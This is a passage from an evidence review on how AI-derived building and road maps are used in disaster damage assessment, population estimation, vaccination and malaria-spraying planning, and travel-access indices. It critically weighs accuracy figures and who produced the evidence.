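When the researchers combined the map's predictions over a wider area, they detected 71% of the damaged facilities but also got more false alarms. They compared the map with a similar one from Google and found agreement of only 0.32 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A map may therefore be good enough for choosing which neighbourhoods to inspect but too unreliable for deciding whether a particular clinic is safe.

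The figures for DISHA's tool also describe areas rather than single buildings. After Hurricane Melissa, the team processed images of 3,776 square kilometres of Jamaica and gave damage scores to more than 385,000 buildings. UN Global Pulse reports an r² of 0.84 to 0.94 between the results and maps that analysts made by hand. This statistic, the square of a correlation, is high if both maps show more damage in the same places. A map that found exactly half of the damaged buildings in every area would have an r² of 1. The result supports using the tool to rank areas, but it doesn't measure how many damaged buildings the tool missed. The comparison also took into account that SKAI mainly detects severe damage and destruction, so another source is needed for lighter damage.

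Repeated maps of one city can be hard to interpret too. In Toamasina, 55% of larger buildings had damage in the February assessment and 43% in the March one, when the images covered less of the city. Many buildings that the model classed as damaged in February appeared undamaged in March. Residents may have repaired some, but Robinson and colleagues could not rule out changes in visibility or disagreement between the model's two runs.

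### Four counts of the damage in Venezuela

Estimates of the number of buildings damaged in Venezuela after the 2026 earthquakes ranged from under a thousand to almost 59,000. The highest was an experimental estimate that Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek made from Sentinel-1 radar data (Pena, 2026, *NASA Estimates Nearly 59,000 Structures in Venezuela Devastated by Earthquakes*). They looked for changes in the radar signal that suggest a structure has shifted or collapsed. HOT published its counts in the dataset *2026 Venezuela earthquake*.

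| Source of the count | Area | What it includes | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official assessments, cited by the World Bank | Venezuela | "Affected", including 190 collapsed | 856 |
| HASTE, Robinson and colleagues | 210 km² of the La Guaira coast | Damaged, where cloud did not block the view | 8,400 of about 69,000 |
| fAIr, *2026 Venezuela earthquake* | Six areas, including Caracas | Minor damage, major damage or destroyed | 22,069 of 220,350 |
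| Radar estimate, Pena | Venezuela | Damaged or destroyed | 58,870 |

Much of the spread comes from differences in the area covered and in what counts as damage. HOT's total includes 18,409 buildings with minor damage. HOT's model flagged 14% of the buildings in La Guaira, Catia La Mar and Caraballeda, the three coastal towns that both HOT and Microsoft mapped. Microsoft found damage to 12% of buildings over a wider stretch of coast. Without minor damage, HOT's figure falls to 3%. Even where the percentages are similar, the models may have flagged different buildings.

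Caracas was harder to assess. HOT's model flagged 13,827 buildings there, while the radar method detected no damage in the same area. HOT warns that most of the damage in Caracas was inside buildings or in weak lower storeys, where an overhead image can't show it, and describes its map of the city as a screening aid for people to review. The official count isn't a dependable check either, because the World Bank found that official data on the damage was limited.

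ACAPS advises readers to treat the satellite figures as a range and to trust results more when several methods produce them. All the satellite sources it compared ranked La Guaira as the worst-hit state, though they differed on whether Carabobo or Caracas came second. Agreement on the worst-hit state may be more useful than an exact count to an agency choosing where to send its first assessment team.

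### From map to decision

*Gigante tecnológico usó inteligencia artificial para rescate de desaparecidos en Venezuela* (Sanchez, 2026) reports that Microsoft had analysed more than 29,000 buildings in Catia La Mar by the evening of 26 June, two days after the earthquakes. AWS reports that HOT delivered building density maps, footprints and damage predictions to early responders within 24 hours. However, the images used for HOT's published damage maps date from 26 June or later, so on the first day agencies were more likely to have maps of where buildings stood than of which ones had fallen. Planners also needed to know which roads were open, and volunteers on Zooniverse, a website for public research projects, searched images for blocked roads and damaged bridges.

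Delivering a map doesn't mean that anyone acted on it. UNDP's *The power of data* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how maps were used. RAPIDA's estimate on 29 June was 1.2 million tonnes of debris, concentrated in the worst-hit parts of La Guaira. By mid-July, after sharper images and field checks, UNDP had raised it to 2.1 million tonnes. At ten tonnes per truck, the load UNDP assumed in Jamaica, a debris plan based only on the first estimate would have allowed for 120,000 truckloads instead of 210,000.

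According to UNDP, the government used RAPIDA's results in its recovery and debris plans to rank municipalities and critical infrastructure and to direct engineering teams. In early July, UNDP and the government sent drones over the areas RAPIDA had prioritised. Qehaja adds in *Better crisis data, faster recovery* that the analysis, refined by drone surveys and inspections, helped separate buildings that were safe to occupy from those that needed repairs.

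These specific decisions are stronger evidence of the maps' use than a list of maps delivered. But UNDP, which runs RAPIDA and helped draft the government's plans, also wrote the account of their success. UNDP doesn't say which municipalities the government would have prioritised without the analysis. La Guaira's destruction was already obvious to people there, so the maps may have changed priorities more in less visible places, or in choosing between neighbourhoods.

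In Jamaica, UNDP used UNOSAT's damage maps to estimate 4.8 million tonnes of debris within days instead of weeks. UN Global Pulse reports that the prime minister referred to the analysis in a briefing to Parliament and that it helped with clearing debris and restoring access to roads. This evidence of use also comes from the organisation behind the tool.

Other accounts don't identify a specific decision made using the maps. In South Lebanon, where conflict can limit access on the ground, UNDP and Lebanon's National Council for Scientific Research used satellite images to estimate $1.38 billion of direct building damage as of 29 April 2026. Qehaja describes the result as evidence for setting recovery priorities, but doesn't say which priorities it changed.

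There is less evidence that relief groups acted on HASTE's maps in Venezuela. Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026) summarises a Microsoft article of 22 September. By that account, Catholic Relief Services and its partner Caritas Venezuela used the maps to find badly hit areas and prioritise aid, and OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, passed the analysis to other organisations. Microsoft also reported that HASTE maps informed decisions within an hour of an earthquake in Colombia in August. The summary doesn't name any place that got help sooner because of a map, and it notes that these uses don't show how many lives AI saved.

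A stronger test would record where an agency planned to send its teams before it received a damage map, where it sent them afterwards, and what they found. None of these accounts does this. The clearest measured gains are in the speed and cost of assessment. Ya Libnan, citing the World Food Programme, reports that SKAI delivers assessments 13 times faster than manual methods and at 77% lower cost. The speed figure does not include the time aid takes to arrive.

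## How are the maps used to count people and plan services?

Outside emergencies, governments and aid agencies use building maps mainly to estimate how many people live in each place. A vaccination programme needs these numbers to order doses, and a census office needs them to divide a country among its field staff. *How Accurate Are High Resolution Settlement Maps at Predicting Population Counts* (Darin, Kashyap and Leasure, 2025) reports that a quarter of countries have national population totals more than ten years old, and that 12 countries last counted their people before 2000.

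Analysts can turn a building map into a population map by spreading an existing census total over the buildings. If the census is too old to trust, they can survey a sample of small areas and use the results to estimate the population elsewhere.

### Starting from a census

WorldPop's *Gridded 2025 Population Estimates for countries in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025) covers 52 countries and territories. WorldPop used a model to divide the projected 2025 population of each district or similar unit among cells about 100 metres wide, based on buildings, roads, night-time lights and other features. The model placed people only in cells where a map shows a settlement. That map combines building footprints and grids from Google, Microsoft and others. It comes from GRID3 (Geo-Referenced Infrastructure and Demographic Data for Development), a programme that produces population and settlement data for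 health and development work.

If the map omits a village, the model assigns the villagers to other settlements in the district. The district's total stays the same, but the estimates for those settlements become too high. Any error in the census or the projection also affects the estimates. WorldPop describes the figures as operational estimates rather than official statistics. For Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), it recommends GRID3's separate national estimates, which use much richer population data.

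### Starting from a survey

The DRC completed its last census in 1984. Boo, Darin and colleagues (2022), in *High-resolution population estimation using household survey data and building footprints*, estimated the population of five western provinces without it. In 2017 and 2018, survey teams visited 926 small areas, or clusters, each with about three hectares of settled land, and counted everyone who lived there. The researchers then compared the counts with building footprints that Ecopia had drawn from satellite images. Their model rests on a simple product:

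people in an area = people per hectare of building × hectares of building on the map

The model uses survey data to estimate the number of people per unit of building area. It makes separate estimates for urban and rural settlements, for each province and for smaller regions within provinces, then adjusts them for the size and spacing of the buildings. It multiplies the adjusted figure by the mapped building area in each 100-metre cell to estimate the cell's population, even where nobody was surveyed. The model is Bayesian, so each estimate comes with a range of plausible values.

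The surveys found more people per hectare of building in rural settlements than in urban ones, probably because towns have more shops and factories, which a footprint map doesn't separate from homes. A model that assumed the same density nationwide would therefore have overestimated the number of people in towns.

To test the model, Boo and colleagues repeatedly withheld a tenth of the clusters and predicted their populations from the rest. The predictions had an R² of 0.79 and missed the true count by an average of 106 people per cluster, or about 29% of the predicted number. The model predicted people per hectare less well, with an R² of 0.47. Much of its success with totals therefore comes from the mapped building area, which has to be roughly accurate for the predictions to hold.

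The test also left out 14 surveyed clusters where the map showed no buildings. The model predicts that nobody lives in such places, because it multiplies by the mapped building area, which is zero. In some other rural clusters, clouds and smoke had hidden many of the buildings, and the model greatly underestimated how many people lived there per hectare of mapped building. The smoke presumably came from farmers burning fields.

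### What calibration can correct

A survey of this kind calibrates the map. If the map misses some homes, each mapped home stands for more people, and the total can still be accurate. But the correction is an average, and the map may miss far more homes in one place than in another.

Suppose two villages each have 1,000 homes and 5,000 people. The map shows all the homes in Village A but only 600 in Village B. A survey of both villages gives 10,000 people for 1,600 mapped homes, or 6.25 per mapped home.

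| | Village A | Village B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real homes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| People | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Mapped homes | 1,000 | 600 | 1,600 |
| Estimate (mapped homes × 6.25) | 6,250 | 3,750 | 10,000 |
| Error | +25% | −25% | 0 |

Calibration corrects the total but not the uneven error between the villages. A health programme that used these estimates to distribute supplies would have the right amount overall but send too little to Village B.

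Calibrating the model separately for different kinds of places can reduce this error. If Village A is urban and Village B is rural, and surveyors have visited enough places of each kind, the model can use 5 people per mapped home in Village A and 8.33 in Village B, and both estimates will be right. If both villages are rural, the model can't distinguish between them.

Boo, Darin and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling public health data gaps through Bayesian high-resolution population estimation*, calibrated mapped building counts separately for urban, peri-urban and rural settlements in Kasaï-Oriental, another Congolese province. Survey teams had counted both buildings and people in 213 clusters, so the model could estimate the real number of buildings from the mapped number. The map had more bias in rural settlements, where mapped and real building counts also matched less closely.

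The model estimated the province's 2024 population at 4.1 million, with a 95% chance that the true number lay between 3.4 million and 4.8 million. The ranges for small areas were much wider. In one part of the Tshilenge health zone, the estimate was 10,949 people, with a range of 5,026 to 21,289. Boo and colleagues suggest that polio campaigns plan for the upper limit, which in that area would require nearly twice as many doses as the central estimate implies.

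### A test against a real census

Tests in the DRC can only compare the model with the few places that survey teams visited. Colombia allowed a better check because its 2018 census recorded how completely workers had covered each enumeration area, the small unit used for counting people. Darin, Kashyap and Leasure selected 319,837 areas where the census had reached at least 95% of the population. They gave their models the census counts for 1,000 areas, had them predict the counts for the rest from six settlement maps, and repeated this with ten random samples.

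The best combination used Google's footprints and a Bayesian model calibrated with building counts from census workers. Its median error was 32% for municipalities, with almost no overall bias, but 148% for single enumeration areas. An error above 100% must be an overestimate, because an estimate can't go below zero. Within a municipality, overestimates in some areas offset underestimates in others, so the figures are much more useful for dividing a national budget than for deciding how many vaccines to carry to one hamlet.

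The errors also varied by region. When the researchers split municipalities by type of settlement, the median error ranged from 17% in parts of Caribe, on the northern coast, to 100% in the most thinly populated parts of Pacifica, a region of dense rainforest. Undetected buildings were a likely cause. Google's map showed no buildings in 24% of the most remote enumeration areas and 5% of the most urban ones. The researchers treated a blank area as a prediction of zero people. Footprints usually gave better estimates than grids, but not in Pacifica and Amazonia.

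Surveying 10,000 areas instead of 500 cut the average error from 44% to 33% for municipalities, but only from 224% to 202% for enumeration areas, so large errors remained. Building counts from the ground seem to have helped more in the places with the poorest maps. In Amazonia, the model calibrated with these counts underestimated municipal populations by a median of 17%, compared with 36% for a model without them.

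Darin and colleagues did not make any of the maps they tested, so their results are independent of Google and Microsoft. The results are less independent of the method, because Darin and Leasure also worked on the 2022 Congolese study. The test may also overstate the method's accuracy, because it left out the areas where census workers had missed the most people. Even in the areas it included, the average error was 91% in hard-to-reach places and 56% elsewhere. Models based on buildings also cannot count nomads or people who sleep outdoors.

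Researchers are also trying to estimate population from data on what people do. Google's Population Dynamics Foundation Model summarises search trends, how busy places are, weather and air quality as a list of numbers for each area. Zhang, Cleary and colleagues (2026), in *Geospatial foundation-model embeddings improve population estimation unevenly across space and scale*, compared these numbers with 23 standard map layers, including night-time lights and building density. With one common type of model, Google's data raised R² from 0.67 to 0.76 in the United States and from 0.29 to 0.43 in Brazil, but only from 0.13 to 0.19 in Nigeria. The model still explained little of the variation in Nigeria, which has the greatest need of the three for better estimates.

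### From settlement outlines to vaccination plans

Health teams need to know where people live as well as how many there are. They use microplans, which set out the settlements and houses a field team will visit and what it must carry. Polio campaigns introduced microplanning to immunisation, and global guidance extended it to routine vaccination in 2002. Local staff traditionally work from lists of villages and headcounts, so teams may never visit a settlement that isn't listed.

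GRID3 makes settlement outlines that staff can check against these lists. GRID3's *New settlement datasets use innovative methods to map communities across sub-Saharan Africa* (2023) explains the process. Software calculates how densely buildings stand in each place and draws contour lines through points of equal density, like the height lines on a hiking map. It then selects the line that encloses all the buildings in a cluster. The 2023 edition has more than 15 million settlements in 50 countries. Some outlines in the first edition turned out to mark crops or rock formations, so the second edition gives the probability that each outline is false.

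Planners lay the settlement outlines over maps of health districts and clinics. They can then assign each settlement to a team, estimate how many children live there, and work out the vaccine, transport and cold storage the team will need. The outlines usually have no names, and one may contain several villages, so local staff still have to match them to places they know.

Health workers in Équateur Province in the DRC had been told that nobody lived along the flood-prone Lokoro River, but GRID3's data showed settlements there (GRID3, 2026). In 2025 a team went by boat, found four villages and gave thirteen children their first vaccine dose. This account comes from the map's maker and involves few children, but it describes a case where the map changed a decision.

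A larger project took place in two health zones of Maniema Province, also in the DRC. *Reaching Never- and Incompletely-Vaccinated Children with Routine Immunization* (Alleman, Tanon and colleagues, 2026) describes how nurses and GRID3 cartographers mapped every inhabited locality in 2022, using satellite images and visits. Volunteers went from house to house and recorded the vaccination status of more than 39,000 children under two. The share who had never had a vaccine was 38% in the Kindu zone and 50% in Kibombo.

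The team printed large maps showing the share of unvaccinated children in each locality, and nurses used them to plan three rounds of vaccination between September 2023 and January 2024. The rounds reached at least 40,000 children under five from more than 90% of the mapped localities. Tracking data showed that teams visited remote and riverside places with many unvaccinated children.

GRID3 and the other organisations that ran the project also wrote this evaluation, which had no comparison zone where nurses planned without the maps. The house-to-house count was probably at least as important as the satellite images, because images can't show which children have been vaccinated. The result supports combining maps with fieldwork, but it doesn't show what an AI-derived map would achieve alone.

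Results from Nigeria are also hard to attribute to the maps. *Leveraging geospatial technology for effective health planning for maternal and child health* covers a pilot of a digital microplanning app in Kaduna and Kano states. Vaccination rates rose steadily in Kaduna's pilot areas, but in Kano they rose modestly in some areas and stagnated in others. More generally, *Routine Immunization Microplanning Challenges and Opportunities in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* finds limited evidence on whether health workers follow microplanning guidelines.

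### Finding houses to spray against malaria

Malaria programmes in Zambia have used building maps for more than ten years and have measured the results. In indoor residual spraying, teams coat the inside walls of homes with insecticide to kill mosquitoes that rest there after biting someone. The World Health Organization defines a successful campaign as one that sprays at least 80% of the homes in its target area, so planners need to know how many homes the area has.

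In 2014 the programme tried counting buildings from satellite images. *Open-source satellite enumeration to map households* (Kamanga, Renn and colleagues, 2015) reports that nine recent graduates, after two days of training, traced the roofs of 270,000 buildings by hand in 15 districts in 22 days. Each person averaged 1,364 buildings a day, while a field team could list 60 to 70, so the researchers concluded that tracing was about 22 times faster. It was also about ten times cheaper, at $1,177 per district compared with $12,062.

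No AI was involved in producing these figures, though supporters of AI-derived maps sometimes cite them. A trained model should be faster still, but the study doesn't show by how much. The field speed came from a personal communication rather than a timed trial. Part of the saving came from covering fewer settlements, because supervisors eventually sent the tracers only to those with at least ten buildings. Kamanga and colleagues did not check whether people slept in the buildings. They excluded roofs smaller than 9 square metres, which were probably toilets or grain stores, and roofs larger than 330 square metres, which were probably churches or warehouses.

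Martin, Bwalya and colleagues (2025), in *A geo-enabled digital tool for microplanning and delivery of indoor residual spray*, report on the use of Reveal, a digital tool for planning and tracking indoor spraying, in 21 Zambian districts from 2016 to 2020. Several of the researchers worked for Akros, the company that went on to develop Reveal. Workers marked probable homes on satellite images by hand, then grouped them into areas small enough for teams to cover. Planners chose which areas to spray. An app showed each team its own position and the marked homes. At each home, a worker tapped the building in the app and recorded whether the team had sprayed it.

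The tool exposed a fault in the way programmes had measured their own success. The usual figure counts only the homes that teams find:

reported coverage = homes sprayed ÷ homes found

true coverage = homes sprayed ÷ (homes found + mapped homes not visited)

Over the five years, teams found 713,135 eligible homes and sprayed 646,980 of them, for a reported coverage of 91%. Including the homes they never visited, the total was 1,124,716, and true coverage was 58%. Across the 40 yearly district campaigns, reported coverage exceeded true coverage by 31.5 percentage points on average, with gaps ranging from 2.8 to 69.4 points. Reported coverage was above 85% in 31 of the campaigns, but true coverage was that high in only three.

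Not all of this gap was a failure, since most of the campaigns had money to spray only part of a district, and people elsewhere may have had bed nets. But even where a campaign aimed to cover the whole district, teams found only 73% of the homes. Field workers also corrected errors in the map, removing about 176,000 marked buildings that weren't homes and adding about 158,000 homes that had been missed.

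The evidence that the tool also raised coverage is weaker. The odds of a team spraying a given home were 3.24 times as high in a district's fourth year with Reveal as in its first, according to the study's results table, although its abstract gives a factor of two. If teams sprayed half the homes in the first year, odds 3.24 times as high would mean 76% in the fourth. But only two districts reached a fourth year, and the analysis included no districts without the tool, so the increase may have come from staff getting better at running campaigns.

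In 2018, planners in Sinda District bought insecticide for spraying homes before the satellite count was ready, so they relied on the census and local headcounts, which were too low. Teams sprayed 57% of the homes that year. The next year, with corrected counts, they sprayed 75%.

Martin and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of three districts. In 2014, surveyors visited randomly chosen strips of land after spraying and found that teams with paper maps of the houses had sprayed 65% and 69% of homes in two districts, while teams without maps had sprayed 54% in the third. All three districts had reported spraying more than 90% of homes. Three districts are too few to rule out other explanations, but this is a fairer test of the maps than a trend over time because it includes a district without maps.

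A separate study in Nchelenge District found that malaria fell further with Reveal than in districts that sprayed without it. Winters, Riley and colleagues (2024) used this work to estimate, in *Cost and cost effectiveness of geospatial planning and delivery tools*, that the tool cut the cost of preventing one case from $18.81 to $16.01 in the first year and to $14.42 by the fifth. Setting it up in one district cost $156,563, on top of other spraying costs. Akros staff wrote most of the cost analysis and contributed to the 2025 study, so the best evidence for Reveal comes largely from its developer.

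Zambia has since moved to AI-derived maps. Chamberlain, Pollard and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing the impact of building footprint dataset choice for health programme planning* that planners used Ecopia's footprints in the 2020–21 campaign and Google's in two districts in 2022 and 2023. They also report that the choice of dataset greatly changes which settlements qualify for spraying. For the 2021 national campaign, the malaria programme adjusted the footprint counts with Reveal's field data. This calibration can leave the same uneven errors between places.

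### Clinics and electricity

Other planning uses have less evidence behind them. In *How Open Buildings is enabling Healthcare delivery in Africa*, Graham and Annkah (2025) of Google describe a planning tool for Rwanda's health ministry, which wants everyone to live within 30 minutes of a health facility. Sand Technologies built the tool using Google's building footprints. It calculates travel times to the nearest facility, identifies places that are too far away and suggests sites for new clinics. Google forecasts that the first clinics planned this way will serve tens of thousands of people.

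Graham and Annkah also write that energy developers count roofs to decide how large to make solar mini-grids, small power networks that serve a village or a group of villages. For example, a developer who expects each home to use half a kilowatt-hour a day would plan for 100 kilowatt-hours in a village with 200 mapped homes. Actual demand would be 125 kilowatt-hours if the map missed 50 homes, or 75 if 50 of the mapped roofs covered grain stores. A short visit to the village would catch either mistake, so the count is most useful for comparing many possible sites before anyone travels.

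The post doesn't name a mini-grid or compare the planned demand with how much electricity customers used. A more specific case is Uganda, which used the same dataset to choose places to electrify, but that account also comes from Google.

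## What do machine-derived road maps add?

A building map shows where people live, but a relief convoy or vaccination team also needs to know how to reach them. Meta (formerly Facebook), Microsoft and others now use trained models to draw roads from satellite images, and volunteers add some of these roads to OSM. The models have added hundreds of thousands of kilometres of road in a few years. It is harder to tell whether a driver could use them to get from one place to another.

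### Why one missing link matters

One missing segment in a road map can make every village beyond it look unreachable, whereas a house missing from a building map leaves the other houses in the right place. Suppose the road to a village has 20 segments and a model has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Real misses tend to cluster, for example where trees hide the road, so the true figure would vary from place to place.

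Developers therefore test whether a mapped road network gives the right routes, as well as whether each pixel is classified correctly. A common measure, Average Path Length Similarity (APLS), compares the length of the shortest route between two points on the mapped network with its length on the real one. A missing bridge barely changes the pixel score, but it lowers the APLS score for every route that crosses the river there.

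### From pixels to a connected network

Microsoft (2021) describes four stages in producing its road detections. A neural network trained on 20,000 labelled images first marks the road pixels. Software then thins the marked strips to lines, improves the connections between them and joins the lines from neighbouring images. The third stage removes roads already in OSM, and in the fourth a classifier discards doubtful detections.

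Microsoft's full dataset went through only the first two stages. In tests of the connected network, precision was 88% and recall 79%, both measured with APLS. A smaller set of roads missing from OSM went through all four stages, and Microsoft reports at least 95% precision for it, or 90% in the United States. The final filter can't recover roads that earlier stages missed, and it may remove some real ones.

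The current release dates from April 2025. Source Cooperative's *Road detections*, a documented copy of it, contains 54.2 million kilometres of road in 235 countries and territories. Microsoft did not process mainland China, Japan or Korea because of restrictions on aerial images, and also left out parts of Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Each road has an estimated width but no date, and the data does not distinguish highways from farm tracks.

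Research models find far fewer roads in unfamiliar regions. In *Towards Satellite Image Road Graph Extraction*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2025) built a worldwide test set from Google Earth images and OSM roads. In Wizwand's table of published scores, *Road Network Extraction on Global-Scale (Out-of-Domain)*, the best model had a recall of only 36% and a precision of 82% in regions outside its training data. The same model had a recall of 74% on a benchmark of American cities, according to Wizwand's *Road Network Extraction on City-Scale (test)*. Its APLS score was 43 out of 100 in the new regions and 70 in the American cities.

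In new regions, then, the model mostly missed roads rather than adding false ones. Harder terrain may explain some of the drop. The labels may also contribute, since the test set uses OSM roads as its reference and *RoadGIE* (2026) points out that their quality varies between regions.

### Human review before a road enters OSM

According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki, Meta's Rapid editor compares the roads a model has predicted with the latest OSM data and offers mappers only the missing ones. A mapper checks each suggestion against satellite imagery, corrects it if necessary and decides whether to add it to the map.

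Meta's team ran the first large test in Thailand. It chose Thailand, and then Indonesia, because OSM had relatively few of their roads, according to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Facebook AI-Assisted Road Tracing*. Facebook reports that the mapped network in Thailand grew from about 450,000 to 970,000 kilometres, and that the team added most of the increase in 18 months. One of the project's leaders estimated that the work would have taken another three to five years without AI.

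Meta then opened the service to everyone, starting with Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda. By Facebook's count, mappers from 137 countries had used the editor by March 2020 and had added more than 200,000 kilometres of road with it. Crowd2Map Tanzania, a humanitarian mapping project, also used the predictions to plan its work, because they show where OSM has gaps.

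These figures measure how much mappers added, not how much of it was correct. Review should remove many false roads, but the Heidelberg Institute for Geoinformation Technology (HeiGIT) warns in *AI-assisted mapping* that reviewers increasingly face more AI-generated data than they can realistically check. Auditing the roads later is also difficult. HeiGIT's *Transparency and Trust in Collaborative Mapping* describes attempts to detect AI-generated roads in OSM automatically, which work best on new additions that people have barely changed. After several rounds of editing, it is hard to tell which roads came from a model, and therefore hard to measure the model's error rate.

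### Which roads are missing, and do the gaps follow income?

The most direct global test of road completeness uses data from before Meta's project began. Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball (2017), in *The world's user-generated road map is more than 80% complete*, compared OSM with satellite images at 45 points per country in most countries, and used a statistical model to estimate completeness elsewhere. By January 2016, OSM had about 83% of the world's roads. It had less than a third of the streets in China, Egypt and Pakistan, but more than 95% in Cuba, Ecuador and Syria.

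The model included income per person, Internet use, population, a measure of open government and local population density. Countries with more open government and wider Internet access had more complete maps. Income had no clear effect of its own, except in the most thinly populated places. Haiti and Nepal were unusually well mapped, because volunteers had mapped them intensively after disasters.

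That does not mean poor and rich countries had equally good maps. Poor countries often have less Internet access, and in this kind of model the resulting gap in map quality counts towards Internet access rather than income. Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball also caution against reading their results as cause and effect.

Within countries, streets were most likely to be missing in small towns and villages. Cities had many local mappers, and roads across nearly empty land were easy to trace.

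Road maps appear to be much less complete in tropical forests. For *Ghost roads and the destruction of Asia-Pacific tropical forests* (Engert, Campbell and colleagues, 2024), 210 trained people spent about 7,000 hours tracing roads in 1.42 million one-kilometre squares of Borneo, Sumatra and New Guinea. They found 1.37 million kilometres of road. In the same squares, OSM had 0.45 million and the Global Roads Inventory Project (GRIP), which relies on official sources, had 0.21 million.

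The two studies' findings on remote places differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball ignored unpaved paths to fields and did not sample uninhabited land. Engert and colleagues included logging tracks and plantation roads. Depending on the comparison map, 35–45% of the missing roads were in plantations and 31–39% in intact forest, so many probably don't lead to a village, though some may be the only way for a vehicle to reach one.

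*Mapping roadless areas in regions with contrasting human footprint* also found larger gaps in OSM where people had changed the land least. Its researchers added the missing roads by hand in two regions, which shrank the apparently roadless area by 27% in one and 28% in the other.

AI could help map forest roads, but they are difficult to detect. The World Resources Institute (WRI), which describes an AI-derived map of such roads in the Congo Basin, notes that they are often unpaved, temporary and soon overgrown. Engert and colleagues judged in 2024 that people were still better than AI at mapping them, though tracing roads across the whole world once would take about 640,000 hours of human work.

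Microsoft's documentation compares its own roads with OSM in several regions. The African figures below add up its five African regions.

| Region | Roads detected (km) | Missing from OSM (km) | Missing as a share of detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9,308,000 | 818,000 | 8.8% |
| Africa | 5,040,000 | 133,000 | 2.6% |
| Middle East | 3,444,000 | 84,000 | 2.4% |
| South America | 4,480,000 | 98,000 | 2.2% |

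On these figures, OSM has its largest gaps in the richest region. But Microsoft accepted less certain roads in the United States, which raises the American total. The table also omits roads that both OSM and the model missed, so if the model finds fewer of the narrow, unpaved roads common in rural Africa, the table understates the gaps there. The GIScience Blog's *Exploring the Value of Microsoft ML Roads for OSM Data Quality Analysis* describes an attempt by HeiGIT researchers to measure OSM's completeness using Microsoft's roads, a method that would miss the same roads.

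Official statistics are also a poor benchmark. *OSM+* (2025) compares OSM with national road lengths from the International Road Federation and finds more complete maps in the United States, Russia and Canada than in China and India. But Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball had already found that the federation's figures were much too low in many countries, and their estimate of the world's total road length was 34% higher.

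The evidence on inequality in road maps is thinner than the evidence for buildings. The main global test of whether income is linked to road-map coverage uses data from 2016, so it can't show whether AI has since narrowed or widened the gaps. Studies that find fewer roads in poor places often measure differences in the roads themselves, rather than in how completely they are mapped. *From Pixels to Progress* (2024), for example, mapped roads from images of 382 poor Chinese counties and found almost twice the road density in the eastern ones as in the western ones.

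### Travel time to a hospital

Analysts usually estimate travel time either along mapped roads or with a friction surface, a grid that gives every cell of land a travel speed. If they use only mapped roads, a missing link may make a village appear unreachable. With a friction surface, they can include travel across the gaps between mapped roads.

In *Global maps of travel time to emergency and tertiary hospitals* (Emilsson, 2026), independent researcher Johan Emilsson calculated driving times along OSM roads from 217,841 hospitals. He found that 96.2% of the world's people live within an hour's drive of one. An older friction surface gives almost the same share, 96.7%, but the two methods' results differ sharply in some poor countries.

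| Country | Within an hour, by mapped roads | Within an hour, by friction surface |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 61.4% | 96.8% |
| Mozambique | 66.5% | 93.6% |
| Ethiopia | 69.8% | 89.8% |

In the DRC, the difference is about 38 million people. Missing roads are only one possible reason. The friction surface also includes clinics, which far outnumber hospitals in these countries, and its health facility data are from 2019. Emilsson left out tracks and footpaths even where OSM has them, so a village at the end of a mapped track could still count as unreachable.

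A road-based estimate can also overstate access. Emilsson drew an outline around the places a driver could reach in an hour, but some people inside it live far from any mapped road. Counting only those within 1.5 kilometres of a reachable point lowers the world figure to 91.0%. Traffic can make journeys longer than estimated. In a Lagos study that Emilsson cites, the friction surface gave a median journey of 5 minutes and a routing program gave 11, but the actual drive took 50.

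### The Rural Access Index

The Rural Access Index is the share of rural people who live within 2 kilometres (a walk of about 20 to 25 minutes) of an all-season road. An all-season road is one that vehicles can use all year, apart from short interruptions in bad weather. The index is an official UN development indicator, and United Nations (2024) metadata lists the World Bank as responsible for monitoring it.

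The UN Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN) calculated a global version using roads from OSM, GRIP and Microsoft. SDSN's *Sustainable Development Report 2023* (2023) sets out the method:

1. Analysts remove urban areas from a population grid.
2. They sort the roads into all-season roads and "exposed" roads, which are mostly unpaved. Microsoft's roads all go into the exposed group, because the data don't include their surface.
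3. Everyone within 2 kilometres of an all-season road counts as having access.
4. People who live near only an exposed road count in proportion to the estimated chance that it is usable all year.

That chance is the product of factors for rainfall, slope and the country's income per person, capped at 1. Income stands in for road maintenance. Suppose 1,000 people live near an exposed road whose rainfall and slope factors multiply to 0.76. In the poorest country, where the income factor is 0.6, about 460 of them would count as having access. In a country with a middling income and a factor of 0.93, about 710 would count, and in the richest country all 1,000 would.

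Because this index's formula includes income, a link between the index and income can't show that poor countries have worse access, though they may well maintain their roads less. SDSN compared the results with earlier versions of the index and with national development statistics but did not check any roads on the ground, so its checks don't measure how much Microsoft's roads improved the estimate. SDSN's *Rural population with access to all-season roads* (2026) still relies on the 2023 calculation.

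The index also leaves out motorcycle trails and rivers. The vaccination team that found four villages along the Lokoro River in the DRC travelled by boat, so a road map would not have shown its route.

### Can a truck get through?

A convoy planner needs to know a road's surface and width as well as where it runs. In *The changing surface of the world's roads*, Randhawa, Randhawa and colleagues (2026) used satellite images from 2020 and 2024 to estimate both for main roads already in OSM. Their model classified the surface of 95.5% of a 9.2-million-kilometre network, nearly half of which had no surface information in OSM.

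The team checked the model against 2,628 road segments that people had classified from sharper images. The model classified 89.2% of them correctly, compared with 64.7% for OSM's surface tags. Many of the OSM tags were out of date, for example where a government had since paved a dirt road. By the model's estimate, 97% of the main road network in Europe and Central Asia is paved, but only 63% in sub-Saharan Africa and 19% in the DRC. Forest cover and narrow roads left more segments unclassified in Central Africa, so the figures there are less certain.

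Randhawa and colleagues combined road surface and width into a passability score. In a flooded part of Punjab, Pakistan, they used it to identify likely supply routes and narrow stretches where trucks could get stuck. The study shows how planners could use the score, but does not report a convoy changing its route because of it. The width estimates are rough because each pixel covers 3 to 4 metres.

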